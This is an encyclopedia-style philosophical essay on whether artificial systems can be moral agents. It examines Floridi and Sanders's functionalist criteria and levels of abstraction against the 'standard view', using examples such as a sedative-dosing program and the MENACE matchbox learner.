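# Mindless Morality: Functionalist Criteria for Artificial Moral Agency

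## Moral agents and the dispute over what makes one

A moral agent is an entity, such as an adult human, that can be the source of morally good or evil action. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that artificial agents such as programs and organisations can also be moral agents, even without free will, mental states or responsibility. They called this "mind-less morality". Philosophers have since disagreed about whether it is a real kind of moral agency or moral agency in name only.

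Suppose a hospital lets a program set sedative doses for patients in intensive care. The program reads heart rate and blood oxygen, adjusts the pump, and revises its own rules based on how earlier patients fared. One night it raises a dose and the patient dies. No nurse touched the pump, and no engineer wrote the rule behind the change, which the program had developed over months of use. Did the program do wrong, or was it only the means of harm, like a faulty valve, so that any wrong belongs to the people who built it, bought it or left it running unattended? On Floridi and Sanders's theory, the program was the source of an evil action, although it would be absurd to blame it.

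A moral patient is an entity that others can wrong, or can benefit in a way that matters morally. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, describes the distinction between moral patients and moral agents as one between recipients and actors, and gives an example in which Tommy destroys Marvin's house. Marvin's loss is the same whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being, but whether Tommy did wrong depends on which of these Tommy is. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, and many people think animals are also patients but not agents. The distinction applies to machines too, so whether the dosing program did wrong is a separate question from whether the hospital would wrong it by switching it off.

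### The standard view

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, review the debate over machines and give the name "standard view" to the position that a moral agent must be rational, must have free will or autonomy, and must be phenomenally conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that agent. One of its main defenders is Deborah Johnson, who in *Computer systems* (2006) takes her conditions from the philosophy of action. For a piece of behaviour to count as an action, and so as something open to moral evaluation, five things must hold:

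1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other mental states, and one of these is an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly; it moves its body in some way.
3. The internal state causes the outward movement.
4. The movement has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on a patient, something that the action can help or harm.

Behdadi and Munthe count four conditions because they merge the effect and the patient into one. Johnson grants that computers meet every condition on the list except having mental states. The dosing program fits her description well. Its internal states change, the change drives the pump, and the drug kills a person, but the program has no mind that intended anything.

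Johnson holds that beliefs and desires would not be enough to make a computer a moral agent. She imagines two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary and who each have a gun within reach. John shoots and Jack does not. The difference is that John formed an intending to act, which Johnson traces to his freedom, and she admits that this freedom is "somewhat mysterious". So even if she were persuaded that certain states of a computer count as beliefs, she would still deny that the computer intends anything in the sense that morality requires.

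She does not conclude that machines are morally neutral. Her example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. The mine exploded without anyone's help, but she refuses to class it with natural objects such as a falling rock, because a designer built it to explode under pressure and soldiers chose where to lay it. She says the same of a program that finds vulnerable computers, infects them and gets better at it with practice: "Even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn." She therefore calls computer systems "moral entities", components of human action that deserve moral scrutiny but are never moral agents by themselves. In the hospital case, she would have us examine the program, its designers and the hospital that deployed it together.

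Kenneth Himma reaches the standard view by starting from accountability, whereas Johnson started from action. For him, an agent is anything that performs acts, so a dog is an agent but a tree is not, because growing leaves is not an act. A moral agent is an agent whose behaviour is subject to moral standards and who is therefore accountable for it. Himma holds that this requires two capacities. The first is choosing acts freely, which rules out a man whom someone has injected with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry. The second is knowing right from wrong, which for Himma means having moral concepts, grasping basic moral principles, recognizing which facts make a rule relevant, and applying the rule correctly in plain cases (setting fire to a person falls under the rule against murder). Behdadi and Munthe quote his more compact 2009 definition, in which a moral agent is an agent that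 can make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules and apply them correctly in paradigm cases.

That definition does not mention consciousness. Himma argues separately that each of the capacities presupposes consciousness, and that praise and censure are rational only towards beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. A reader can accept the definition without accepting this argument.

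Consciousness is nonetheless the condition that writers in this debate most often say machines fail, and according to Behdadi and Munthe, most of them simply assume that machines lack it. Himma is a partial exception, since he allows that a sufficiently sophisticated machine could be conscious. Rationality is less of an obstacle. Behdadi and Munthe point to stock-trading systems, clinical decision systems and the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which seem able to meet an ordinary standard of practical rationality within their narrow domains. Some writers hold that no artefact could have free will, while others leave the question open. Semler drops the consciousness requirement and still finds that large language models and reinforcement learning systems, as they stood at the start of 2025, fall short of moral agency. They lack mental states, and hence intentional action, as well as moral understanding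 and responsiveness to moral reasons. Part of that verdict rests on empirical results and may not hold for later systems, though the same requirements would apply to them.

Philosophers disagree about how much the traditional notion demands. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes moral agents as those we expect to meet the demands of morality, and gives several readings of what this takes. On the weakest, an agent need only be able to follow rules such as those against murder and stealing, even if its only motive is fear of punishment. An intermediate reading requires altruistic impulses. On the Kantian reading, the agent must be able to rise above its feelings and act for the sake of the moral law. The weakest reading is closest to what Floridi and Sanders propose, but it still differs, because the agent's fear is a mental state and their proposal requires none.

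### The functionalist view

The functionalist view holds that moral agency requires only certain observable behaviour and dispositions. As Behdadi and Munthe point out, functionalists take moral agency to consist in this behaviour, while defenders of the standard view treat the behaviour only as an indicator of the capacities that matter. Floridi and Sanders require that an agent be interactive (it and its environment can act on each other), autonomous (it can change its state without a direct external stimulus) and adaptable (its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state). They count such an agent as a moral agent if it can also cause moral good or evil. The dosing program looks like a good candidate under these criteria.

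Behdadi and Munthe use "functionalist" only for the claim, made by Floridi and Sanders, that we can settle whether the dosing program is a moral agent without first settling whether it has beliefs. In the philosophy of mind, functionalism is instead the theory that a state is a belief or a pain because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. A functionalist of that kind might conclude that the dosing program has beliefs, provided its states play the right roles, but Floridi and Sanders do not draw that conclusion.

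Neither doctrine implies the other. Someone who believes in immaterial souls could easily accept mindless morality. A functionalist about the mind could agree with Johnson that moral agency requires mental states, but add that machines may one day have them. The meaning of "functionalist" varies even within the debate on moral agency. Semler also calls her approach functionalist, but she sets a far higher bar for moral agency than Floridi and Sanders do.

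### Why widen the class of agents?

Floridi and Sanders were partly motivated by a mismatch they saw in the history of ethics. They find in Kant and many Christian writers the view that moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, who can be treated rightly or wrongly, are the same beings. From the 1960s, environmental ethics extended the class of patients to animals and then to the inanimate environment, but hardly anyone extended the class of agents. Secular thought had meanwhile stopped counting gods and spirits as agents, which left only human beings. Each person's moral burden therefore grew as more things came to count as patients. Business ethics had admitted companies and governments as agents, but only as collections of people who were the true source of the organization's actions.

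On its own, this is a weak reason, because the class of moral agents need not match the class of moral patients. A theory on which rabbits can be wronged but cannot do wrong is not thereby lopsided. Being able to suffer and being able to act wrongly are different abilities, and some creatures may well have one without the other.

Floridi and Sanders also had a practical motive. They observed that teams write most software, that managers' decisions may shape it as much as programmers' do, and that much of it relies on ready-made components of uncertain origin. Maintenance keeps changing a program long after the people who first wrote it have left. Automated tools write some of the code, and programs running on the same system interact in ways that nobody foresaw. When such software does harm, it may be impossible to identify a person who caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's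 *Computing and Moral Responsibility* makes the more general point that attributing responsibility, already hard, becomes harder as computing spreads into daily life and takes over more decisions.

The case for a wider class is stronger here, though it depends on how we read the facts. Johnson denies that ignorance changes anything. She says that designers and users who release a program whose behaviour they cannot foresee are "engaging in risky behavior" and bear the risk themselves. Other writers would divide the responsibility among everyone involved in the system. In the hospital case, the engineers, the manager who approved the purchase and the ward that stopped checking the pump might each bear a small share. These replies work when the people responsible for a harm are merely hard to identify. Floridi and Sanders need cases in which the humans involved are not sufficiently responsible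 for the harm, and their earlier joint work examined whether learning systems provide such cases.

### From "artificial evil" to mindless morality

Moral philosophy had long divided evil into moral evil, such as war and torture, which comes from human agency, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and disease, which does not. Floridi and Sanders, in *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics* (2001), noticed that technology keeps moving the boundary between the two. A death from smallpox would now count as a moral evil, because people have the power to prevent it. They also noticed harms that fit neither category well. Their examples include a monitor that reboots during surgery because its software conflicts with other programs in use, putting the patient at greater risk. They proposed a third category, artificial evil, for such cases.

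The obvious objection is that any evil done by artificial agents is really human evil. If a believer can blame the creator for earthquakes, we can blame programmers for what their programs do. Floridi and Sanders accept this for things like pollution, whose behaviour depends directly on what people do. But they compare artificial agents that regulate themselves to children, whose parents may deserve some of the blame for what they do but are not normally held responsible for their wrongs. This comparison is less helpful than it seems, since we stop blaming parents largely because children grow up to understand what they are doing, and critics say machines lack exactly that kind of understanding. Floridi and Sanders also compare artificial agents to pets, which can do many kinds of harm without being responsible for it. This comparison fits better, but owners are still held responsible for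 what their dogs do.

Floridi and Sanders also based an argument on how people obtain software. An engineer who sold a program under contract was responsible for its performance, but it is unclear who is responsible for a program that arrives at the click of a mouse, perhaps without the user noticing. Some programs also make random choices or learn from experience, as they believed the chess computer Deep Blue had done. They thought it reasonable to conclude that some harms are the direct responsibility of neither human beings nor nature.

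This work draws on information ethics, a theory that Floridi had been developing since the late 1990s. Unlike most ethical theories, which begin with the agent and what it ought to do, information ethics begins with the patient, the entity acted on. Floridi and Sanders describe it as an environmental ethics in which the data entity takes the place of life. They model both agents and patients as packages of data and the operations on those data. An action is a message from agent to patient, and it is evil if it can damage the patient's welfare severely and unnecessarily. To formalize this for computer systems, people first rank the system's possible states from better to worse, in what the theory calls an entropy structure. An action is then evil if it can lead from any state to a worse one, and good if it never does. On this account, a program can both commit and suffer evil.

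Mindless morality doesn't depend on that last claim. The person who dies in the hospital is a moral patient on any theory, so we can ask whether the dosing program did evil without deciding whether anyone can wrong a database. Information ethics contributed a definition of evil based on what happens to the patient. This definition leaves out the agent's state of mind before the argument about agents begins.

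*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) developed the 2001 paper's sketch of what an agent is into a fuller account, but weakened the requirement for autonomy. In the 2001 paper, an autonomous agent acted "in pursuit of its own goals"; in the 2004 paper, it only had to be able to change state without a stimulus. Although Johnson and Miller (2008) criticised the 2004 paper in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, they called it seminal and credited it with drawing attention to the moral status of computer systems. Floridi restated the theory on his own in 2013 and 2014 with the same three criteria. The abstract of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* describes the approach's primary "cost" as extending the classes of agents and moral agents to include artificial ones. Critics who raise the trivialisation objection see a much more serious problem. They argue that such low criteria admit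 so much, or imply so little, that there is no longer any point in calling something a moral agent.

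## Levels of abstraction and the likeness between humans and artificial agents

Floridi and Sanders base their case for artificial moral agents on what they call the method of abstraction. They adapted it from formal methods, a branch of computer science that uses discrete mathematics to specify what a system does. Under this method, a claim such as "the dosing program is an agent" is incomplete until we state which features of the program we are considering.

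### Observables and levels

Floridi introduces the method with an overheard conversation. Anne says that something has an anti-theft device, is kept in a garage when not in use and has had only one owner. Ben says it has a replacement engine, fresh paint and very worn leather. Carole says the old engine used too much fuel, the market value is stable and spare parts are expensive. They are probably discussing a car, though it could be a motorcycle or even an aeroplane. Anne describes it as an owner would, Ben as a mechanic and Carole as an insurer. They do not contradict each other, because each describes different features.

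*The Method of Levels of Abstraction* (Floridi, 2008) starts its formal account with the typed variable, which is a name together with the set of values it may take. An observable is a typed variable plus a statement of which feature of the system it stands for. Suppose Peter and Ann both use a variable *h* whose values are rational numbers. If Peter's *h* stands for a person's height in feet and Ann's for height in metres, they have the same typed variable but different observables. An observable need not come from measurement or even perception, since a modeller may construct one purely for an analysis.

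A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Carole's level might consist of running cost, market value and maintenance cost. A level is lower, or more concrete, than another if it includes the other's observables and adds more. If a buyer called Delia joins the conversation and considers everything that Anne and Ben do, her level is lower than both of theirs. A level can also be more detailed because its observables take finer values. For a driver in Rome, a traffic light is red, amber or green, but an engineer building one would need wavelengths.

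Floridi also specifies which combinations of values can really occur. The definition of a traffic light's colour allows all four lights at a crossroads to be green at once, so a description of the crossroads has to rule that out. When he links several levels in one analysis, he requires the more detailed descriptions to satisfy the constraints in the more abstract ones.

### Why agency needs a stated level

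Floridi treats agency the way Alan Turing treated thinking. In 1950 Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game. In the usual version today, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden computer and has to say which is which. Floridi (2010), in *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, describes this game at several levels of abstraction. The most abstract level has a single observable, whether the interrogator identified the players correctly. A second level records the interrogator's guess, and a third records the sequence of questions and replies. None of these levels includes what the players look like or what they are made of. Critics who complain that the test ignores creativity are therefore objecting to Turing's choice of level, and Floridi thinks they can hardly make their complaint precise without a notion like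 levels of abstraction.

Floridi thinks "agent" is hard to define because people who argue about agents don't share a level of abstraction, so they keep adjusting their definitions without reaching agreement. Mathematicians can define their terms exactly because they share a level without having to mention it. Floridi proposes choosing a level first and then working out what counts as an agent there. According to *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, moral agency depends on a level, and the level depends on how one chooses to describe a system and its context.

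Floridi also compares Turing's test to a driving test, which lets society license drivers without defining acceptable driving in terms of eyesight and reaction times. But if a driving test regularly passed reckless drivers, we would change it, because we have some idea of good driving that does not come from the test. Similarly, we can ask whether a level of abstraction chosen for moral agency is a good one, and we cannot answer that from the level itself.

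### From earthquakes to agents

To find the right level, Floridi and Sanders consider what makes a human being, whom they call Jan, an agent at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can settle whether something is an agent only at a stated level of abstraction.
2. Adult human beings are the standard moral agents, so the right level must count them as agents.
3. At a first level, LoA1, an agent is any system that initiates a change in its environment. Jan is an agent at LoA1, but so is an earthquake.
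4. Earthquakes are not agents, so LoA1 is too abstract.
5. A second level, LoA2, adds interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Jan still qualifies, but an earthquake does not.
6. LoA2 is therefore the right level for deciding what is an agent.
7. Some programs and organisations also qualify at LoA2, so they are agents too, and those that can cause moral good or evil are moral agents.

Floridi illustrates the conclusion with a hospital ward seen through a security camera. Two entities, H and W, record facts about a patient's health, decide for themselves when to change the temperature, and revise their procedures depending on which treatments have worked. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is an artificial agent. Floridi asks whether the reader can tell which is which, and argues that anyone who cannot should accept that moral agents include artificial ones.

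H and W share the structure of a transition system, which consists of a set of states and a set of operations that lead from one state to another. An entity's state at a given moment is the set of values its observables have at that moment. Some operations take input from the environment or produce output, while others occur inside the entity. In both H and W, experience can also change the rules that govern these operations. The likeness is real but limited, because it concerns how states change and leaves open what the states are. A nurse's belief, a number in the dosing program's memory and a company's budget could all play the same part.

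According to Behdadi and Munthe, functionalists call this approach less anthropocentric because the standard view works at a very low level of abstraction, which keeps its criteria closely tied to adult humans. Moving to a higher level removes features peculiar to humans but preserves the structure that made humans good examples of moral agents. Floridi contrasts his approach with theories that count supernatural beings as moral agents, since those theories work at the human level or a lower one. He wants a vocabulary that applies equally to people, animals, companies and programs, without assuming that only people qualify.

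That is an advantage only if the features left out really are human peculiarities. Requiring moral agents to have human parents would plainly be anthropocentric, but requiring them to understand why killing is wrong would not be anthropocentric in the same way, because aliens or future machines could meet that requirement, even if only humans do so today. Floridi and Sanders also use human beings as the standard for testing every proposed level in step 2 of their own argument.

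### Many levels pass the test

Step 6 does not follow from steps 1 to 5, which show only that a suitable level must include adult humans and exclude earthquakes. Many levels do both. Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, requires free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. Jan meets these conditions and an earthquake does not. The dosing program probably fails them too, so a reader who accepted steps 1 to 5 could adopt Himma's level and reject step 7.

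"Observable" is a technical term here, and its definition requires only a declared set of values and a statement of what they represent. "Understands that killing is wrong", with the values yes and no, seems to satisfy it, even if nobody can observe whether Jan knows right from wrong. The method of abstraction therefore gives no reason to prefer LoA2 to a level that includes moral understanding. Floridi and Sanders have a separate reason for leaving out mental states, which is that we have no guaranteed access to them, but the comparison between Jan and an earthquake doesn't support that reason.

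A defender of LoA2 could instead argue that we should add no more to LoA1 than we must, and Floridi does describe his strategy as minimalist. But this principle also counts against LoA2. An earthquake is excluded if it fails any one of the three criteria. If it fails adaptability, for example, a level that added only adaptability to LoA1 would exclude earthquakes, keep humans and be more abstract than LoA2, so the other two criteria are superfluous as far as this argument goes.

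We might want all three to exclude other things, such as rocks and pendulums. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the conclusion depend on which examples we start with. Defenders of the standard view could add spam filters to the list of things that are obviously not moral agents, and LoA2 would then be too abstract for the same reason that LoA1 was.

Floridi is more cautious than the numbered steps suggest, writing that the right level is "probably" one that includes the three criteria, which he draws from earlier work on artificial agents. He also considers requiring agents to pursue goals, and accepts that both H and W could meet this condition. He leaves it out because a level without goals makes it easier to study harms that arise from groups and institutions. That may be a good reason, but it comes from what he wants to study. A level that included goals would have counted humans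 as agents and excluded earthquakes equally well.

### A likeness produced by omission

The case of H and W has a different weakness. Nobody can tell two things apart from a description that leaves out everything that distinguishes them. In one of Floridi's own examples, someone watches a game of chess but can see only which column of the board each piece occupies. A bishop's move then looks exactly like a rook's move along a row, and captures seem to happen at random, but nobody would conclude that bishops are rooks. Combining this view with one that shows only the rows restores the difference, along with the rest of the game.

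Critics have similarly used the method against artificial moral agents. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, apply Floridi and Sanders's levels to distinguish human moral agents from computers. They picture a program as controlled by a table that it may or may not be able to modify. They hold that even if the program could modify the whole table, and so met Floridi and Sanders's conditions, its designer would retain strong moral responsibility.

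Still, a level of abstraction can omit differences without being faulty. Zoologists class whales with bats despite the obvious differences in size and habitat, and they are right to, because the features that mammals share explain a good deal else about them. The objection to LoA2 has to be that it omits something that matters to moral agency, perhaps whether H understood that the patient would die. Floridi and Sanders would reply that this matters to whether H is to blame, but not to whether H is a moral agent. They may be right. But the comparison of H with W persuades only people who already agree, because anyone who thinks understanding matters to moral agency will say that the camera failed to record the relevant difference.

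Even an observer who looks only at behaviour need not stop at LoA2. Floridi gives the example of a coin. A description of a single toss, as heads or tails, cannot show whether the coin is fair, but a description of many tosses can. Moral understanding may likewise show over months, in how someone handles an unfamiliar case or responds to a colleague's objection, and would not be visible in a few minutes of film. H and W might look the same on the security camera but quite different to somebody who had worked with both for a year.

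### Does anything go?

If agency exists only relative to a level of abstraction, and people choose the level, they can seemingly make anything an agent by describing it suitably. Floridi's discussion of a swinging pendulum adds to this suspicion. He writes that the pendulum appears autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptive at a level that leaves out gravity and resistance. It becomes adaptive if we include air resistance, and interactive if we also observe its whistling. He does not say whether it is still autonomous at that point, but if it is, it meets all three criteria for agency.

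The dosing program raises the same worry from the other direction. A nurse who sees only readings and doses will find that the program's rules change with experience, while an engineer who can read the code will find fixed instructions that update some stored numbers. Floridi accepts that learning software is adaptive at a level like the nurse's but not at one like the engineer's, so the program is an agent only at the nurse's level. It would be odd if the program were the source of an evil action at one level but not at the other. Floridi's rule that linked levels must be consistent does not solve this problem, because the nurse and the engineer can agree on every dose the program gave and still disagree about whether it was an agent.

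Floridi replies that his method allows for pluralism without relativism, because we can rank levels by how well they meet the requirements of a task, such as informativeness, coherence, elegance, explanatory power and consistency with the data. In his wine example, acidity and colour are relevant to judging a wine, price and supplier to ordering it, and serving temperature to storing and serving it. Someone who tried to order wine using only the tasting observables would be making a mistake, whatever their preferences. Floridi also insists that most things are not agents at any level, such as the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall. The pendulum is awkward for this claim, but he could say that a level at which a pendulum counts as adaptive is a poor one, since it adds nothing to our understanding of how pendulums move.

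This is a good answer to the charge that anything goes, but it does not place LoA2 above its rivals. Floridi's standards can conflict. By his own account, a lower level yields a model that contains more information, so informativeness favours a level that includes moral understanding, while elegance may favour LoA2. To settle the conflict we need to know the purpose of the description, which is not part of a set of observables. In *On Floridi's Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2014), Jan van Leeuwen raises the related problem of how to specify levels at all, and suggests that they may need annotations, outside the formal definition, to indicate the intended perspective.

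LoA2 serves some purposes well. After the death in the hospital, an investigator may want to know which part of the system raised the dose and whether it is likely to do so again. Treating the program as something that acts on its surroundings and changes its own rules helps answer those questions. To learn how the hospital came to rely on the program, the investigator would need other observables, such as who chose its targets and who decided to leave it unattended.

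Johnson and Miller object to "untethering" computer systems from their designers and from the social conditions in which people make and use them. The objection applies to LoA2, which leaves out the designer and the hospital. The designer may be hard to find at any level. Behdadi and Munthe quote a passage in which Grodzinsky and colleagues accept that a program might change so much that its designer's original intentions can no longer be seen at some level, but deny that this relieves the designer of responsibility.

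Floridi can reasonably reply that an inquiry can combine LoA2 with a level that includes designers and owners, just as the rows and columns together give the whole game of chess. Johnson and Miller's objection therefore applies only to using LoA2 alone, which the method does not require. But the combined description would also suit Johnson, who already wants us to examine the program together with the people behind it. She and Floridi could agree on all the facts in it and still disagree about whether the program was a moral agent or only a component of human action.

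In *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012), Richard Lucas argues more broadly that no levels of abstraction are natural, and that LoA2 is too artificial and too simple to count as a natural characterisation of morality. Floridi does write that there are "natural" levels at which learning programs are agents, so Lucas is criticising a claim Floridi makes. But if no level is natural, the standard view's level isn't either, and artificiality is not a defect specific to LoA2. Floridi could also stop calling his levels natural and defend them only by their usefulness.

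The charge of simplicity is harder to answer. Lucas finds Floridi and Sanders's examples particularly problematic, and uses a table of the relationships between the three criteria to suggest where they might be strengthened. A simple description can be the best one for a particular purpose, and three criteria may be enough to trace which component raised the dose. But they are enough for a theory of moral agency only if an entity can do wrong without understanding or intending anything, and Floridi and Sanders have to establish that independently of their choice of level of abstraction.

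## The three criteria: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

Floridi and Sanders define their three criteria in terms of transition systems, which move from one state to another through operations called transitions. A transition is external if it takes input from the environment or produces output, and internal if it does neither. The dosing program makes an external transition when it receives and stores a heart-rate reading, and an internal one when it recalculates its averages at midnight without any new reading.

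Whether a transition is internal depends on the level of abstraction. Someone who records a car's speed but not the position of its accelerator will see the car reach 60 miles an hour for no apparent reason, so at this level the change is internal. Adding the accelerator to the description makes the same change external. Leaving out details can also make a transition non-deterministic, meaning that the same state may lead to any of several others.

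Floridi's *The Ethics of Information* (2013) keeps the three criteria of the 2004 paper, which we can restate in these terms:

- Interactivity requires external transitions, such as a reading that comes in or a dose that goes out.
- Autonomy requires internal transitions, and therefore at least two states.
- Adaptability requires that the system's interactions can change its transition rules, which govern how it goes from one state to the next.

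The dosing program is adaptable if, after several patients react badly, it starts giving a smaller dose for the same readings. Giving a smaller dose because the readings have changed is not enough, since a program with fixed rules would do that too.

### Thirty seconds of video

To show what each criterion contributes, Floridi looks for an example of every combination. He describes them all at one level of abstraction, limited to what an ordinary video camera would record in about 30 seconds. This excludes touch, long-term effects and anything the viewer already knows about the objects.

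| Example | Criteria it meets in the video |
|---|---|
| Rock | None |
| Postbox or mill | Interactivity only |
| Pendulum | Autonomy only |
| No example given | Adaptability only |
| Juggernaut | Interactivity and autonomy |
| Thermostat | Interactivity and adaptability |
| Solar system or other closed system | Autonomy and adaptability |
| Human being | All three |

Only the human being is an agent at this level. The verdicts could change at another level, even for the rock. A rock reflects light, but Floridi says this observation belongs to a much finer level. If the camera ran long enough to record erosion, the rock would count as interactive.

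Floridi gives no example of something adaptable but neither interactive nor autonomous, because he finds such a thing difficult to conceive of at this level. His definition makes it impossible at any level, since a system is adaptable only if its interactions can change its rules. But by that definition the solar system can't be adaptable either, and he classes it as adaptable and not interactive. He may be thinking of the planets acting on one another, but then "interaction" no longer means an exchange between a system and its environment.

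The table classifies the thermostat as interactive and adaptable. But a few pages later Floridi describes a hospital thermostat that monitors the patients' well-being as well as the temperature, and says this more sophisticated device is "neither autonomous nor adaptive". The two classifications don't strictly contradict each other, because they are made at different levels of abstraction. The table's level includes only what the camera records, while the hospital level includes the patients' data, the temperature, the state of the device and its signal to the heater.

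But the change of level does not explain the difference very well. If the camera cannot record the temperature, the thermostat will seem to switch the heater on for no reason. It should then look autonomous, since Floridi says the same of a device whose colour responds to changes nobody has observed.

In the table, Floridi seems to use "adaptable" loosely, for anything that adjusts its output to its surroundings. A stricter reading is possible but less likely. If somebody in the video turns the dial from 18 to 21 degrees, that interaction changes the rule by which the thermostat responds to the temperature, and the hospital device as Floridi describes it has no dial. On this reading, though, a washing machine with a choice of programmes would also be adaptable, and adaptability would have little to do with learning.

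He is loose in the same way about SmartPaint, a coating whose electrical properties change when the structure beneath it vibrates in ways that may lead to fractures. He describes it at three levels:

1. An observer who records only the paint's electrical properties sees them change without a cause, so the paint appears autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptive.
2. If the observer also records the vibrations, the paint becomes an agent, because it "adapts its state" to this input.
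3. If the observer adds a model of how the paint works, the vibrations turn out to determine the changes directly, and the paint is no longer an agent.

But adapting its state doesn't make the paint adaptable under the definition, which requires that past interactions change how it responds to the same vibrations. Nothing in the example suggests that they do.

Others also use the looser definition. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, calls a self-driving car's navigation system adaptive because it reroutes around obstacles, although a route planner with fixed rules could do that. The stricter definition is preferable because the looser one makes nearly every control device adaptable, including the hospital thermostat that Floridi says is not. He allows that a futuristic thermostat would be an agent if it were autonomous and could regulate its own operating criteria, and he cites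 in a footnote a newspaper article about the Nest learning thermostat.

### How little autonomy requires

In moral philosophy, autonomy usually means self-government. An autonomous person acts on values she accepts as her own, and can reflect on them and change them. Floridi and Sanders require only that a system sometimes changes state unprompted. A pendulum does this in the 30-second video, and so does a digital clock when its display goes from 6:59 to 7:00.

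Behdadi and Munthe rename the autonomy criterion "independence" to avoid misunderstanding. They cite Noorman and Johnson, who observe that this use of "autonomy" does not fit standard philosophical usage, and add that in writing about combat robots the word simply means that no human is in direct control. Floridi and Sanders mean something slightly different again. A heat-seeking missile is autonomous in the military sense because it needs no human control after launch, but if it only responds to what its sensors detect, it does not meet Floridi and Sanders's criterion.

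Floridi's examples make his autonomy criterion sound more demanding than it is. In his hospital case, H and W change their states "in a self-governed way" and take "flexible decisions". He also says that autonomy gives an agent some independence from its builders. His example is Deep Blue, which he says learnt from so many games that its programmers could not explain its play in chess terms. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi 2021) instead uses Deep Blue as an example of a system that relied on hand-crafted rules and did not learn from experience as later systems do. Even if Floridi's account were right, it would illustrate autonomy poorly, because learning from games is adaptability, and the programmers' inability to explain a move does not make the move an internal transition.

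### A machine made of matchboxes

Many machines are interactive and autonomous, so the theory relies mostly on adaptability to distinguish agents from other machines. Floridi explains adaptability with MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which the computer scientist Donald Michie described in 1961. MENACE learns to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). It has no electronic parts and consists of 304 matchboxes, one for each position it may face. Each box contains coloured beads that stand for the squares it could choose. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position and takes out a bead at random.

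After the game, the operator adjusts the boxes MENACE used, of which there are at most five. If MENACE lost, the operator removes from each of these boxes the bead for the play it made. After a draw the operator duplicates each of those beads, and after a win quadruplicates them.

Suppose a box starts with four beads for each of three plays, A, B and C, so that each play has a 1/3 chance of being chosen. MENACE plays A from this position in three games and loses them all, which removes three A beads. It then plays B in a fourth game and wins, which adds three B beads. The box now holds one bead for A, seven for B and four for C. A's chance has fallen from 1/3 to 1/12, B's has risen to 7/12, and C's is still 1/3 because the total is still twelve. After one more loss with A, the box would contain no A beads and MENACE could never make that play from that position again.

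When MENACE loses a game, a bead is removed for every move it made, including the good ones. But over many games, bad moves lead to losses more often than good moves do. According to Floridi, MENACE eventually becomes unable to choose a losing play.

Floridi then considers MENACE at three levels of abstraction. Someone who watches a single game sees the board after each move and the result. At this level MENACE is interactive and autonomous but not adaptive, because an observer cannot tell from one game whether its way of choosing moves ever changes. Someone who watches a whole tournament can apply standard statistical tests to the results and find that its play is changing. At this level MENACE is adaptive and therefore an agent. Someone who can also see inside the boxes and read the instructions finds that the operator always picks a bead at random and adds or removes beads by the same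 rules, so only the contents of the boxes change. Floridi concludes that at this level MENACE is not adaptive and so "fails to be an agent".

Floridi's claim that MENACE is autonomous in a single game is questionable. Every move it makes is output, and every move after its first also responds to the opponent, so all its transitions during a game are external under the definition of a transition system. Floridi seems to call it autonomous because its moves are non-deterministic, so an observer can't tell from the position which square it will choose. But being unpredictable is different from changing state without being prompted. A clock changes state unprompted but is predictable, while a slot machine is unpredictable but does nothing until somebody pulls the lever.

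### The machine or the observer's ignorance

MENACE's matchboxes work the same way whether or not anyone looks inside them, so it is strange that it should stop being an agent when somebody does. The dosing program raised the same problem, since it was an agent at the nurse's level but not at the engineer's. For software, Floridi chooses the level by what users can access. When users could read a program's code, the right level included the program's whole state. Users of commercial software usually cannot read the code, so he prefers a level that hides it, and at that level software that learns counts as an agent.

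Like MENACE, any system that learns by a fixed method stops being adaptable once its description includes everything that learning alters. Let *s* be the system's current state, *x* its input and *r* the settings that determine its rule. One law gives the next *s* from the present *s*, *x* and *r*, and another gives the next *r*. If we treat *s* and *r* together as one larger state, a single unchanging law gives the next value of that state from its present value and the input. If the brain obeys fixed physical laws, this applies to human beings as well.

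Some critics think we should trust the more detailed view. Grodzinsky and colleagues argue that when the table controlling a program is fixed, the program can be distinguished from a human being in the designer's view, though not in the user's. They conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Timaite and Castelle (2025) go further in *Agents Without Agency*, arguing that agency emerges from social interactions, can vary with the observer and the setting, and cannot be located in an individual. They also point out that companies may benefit from persuading the public that their models are agents, because this can shift blame away from the companies. If hiding the code were enough to make a program an agent, a company could gain this advantage just by keeping its code secret.

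Floridi answers that people always choose a level of abstraction for a reason, and that this reason is what needs justifying. We can build a good reply on this, though that reply would go beyond what he says.

We can leave something out of a description even when we know it. Michie knew exactly how the matchboxes worked, but he could still record the results of 200 games and ask whether MENACE was improving. The level of abstraction determines what we ask about, but the answer depends on how the machine behaves. If somebody glued the beads to the bottom of each box and had the operator point to one at random, MENACE would not improve, however little the spectators knew.

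Comparing MENACE with humans strengthens this reply. A complete description of Jan's brain might show only fixed laws acting on changing connections between cells, and at that level she would not be adaptable either. Floridi and Sanders assume that humans are agents, so a level at which nobody is an agent must be the wrong one for deciding whether MENACE is.

This reply weakens Floridi's own position. If Michie can use the tournament level while looking into the open boxes, then access to the code does not determine which level is appropriate, and locked software is no more an agent than the same software with its code visible.

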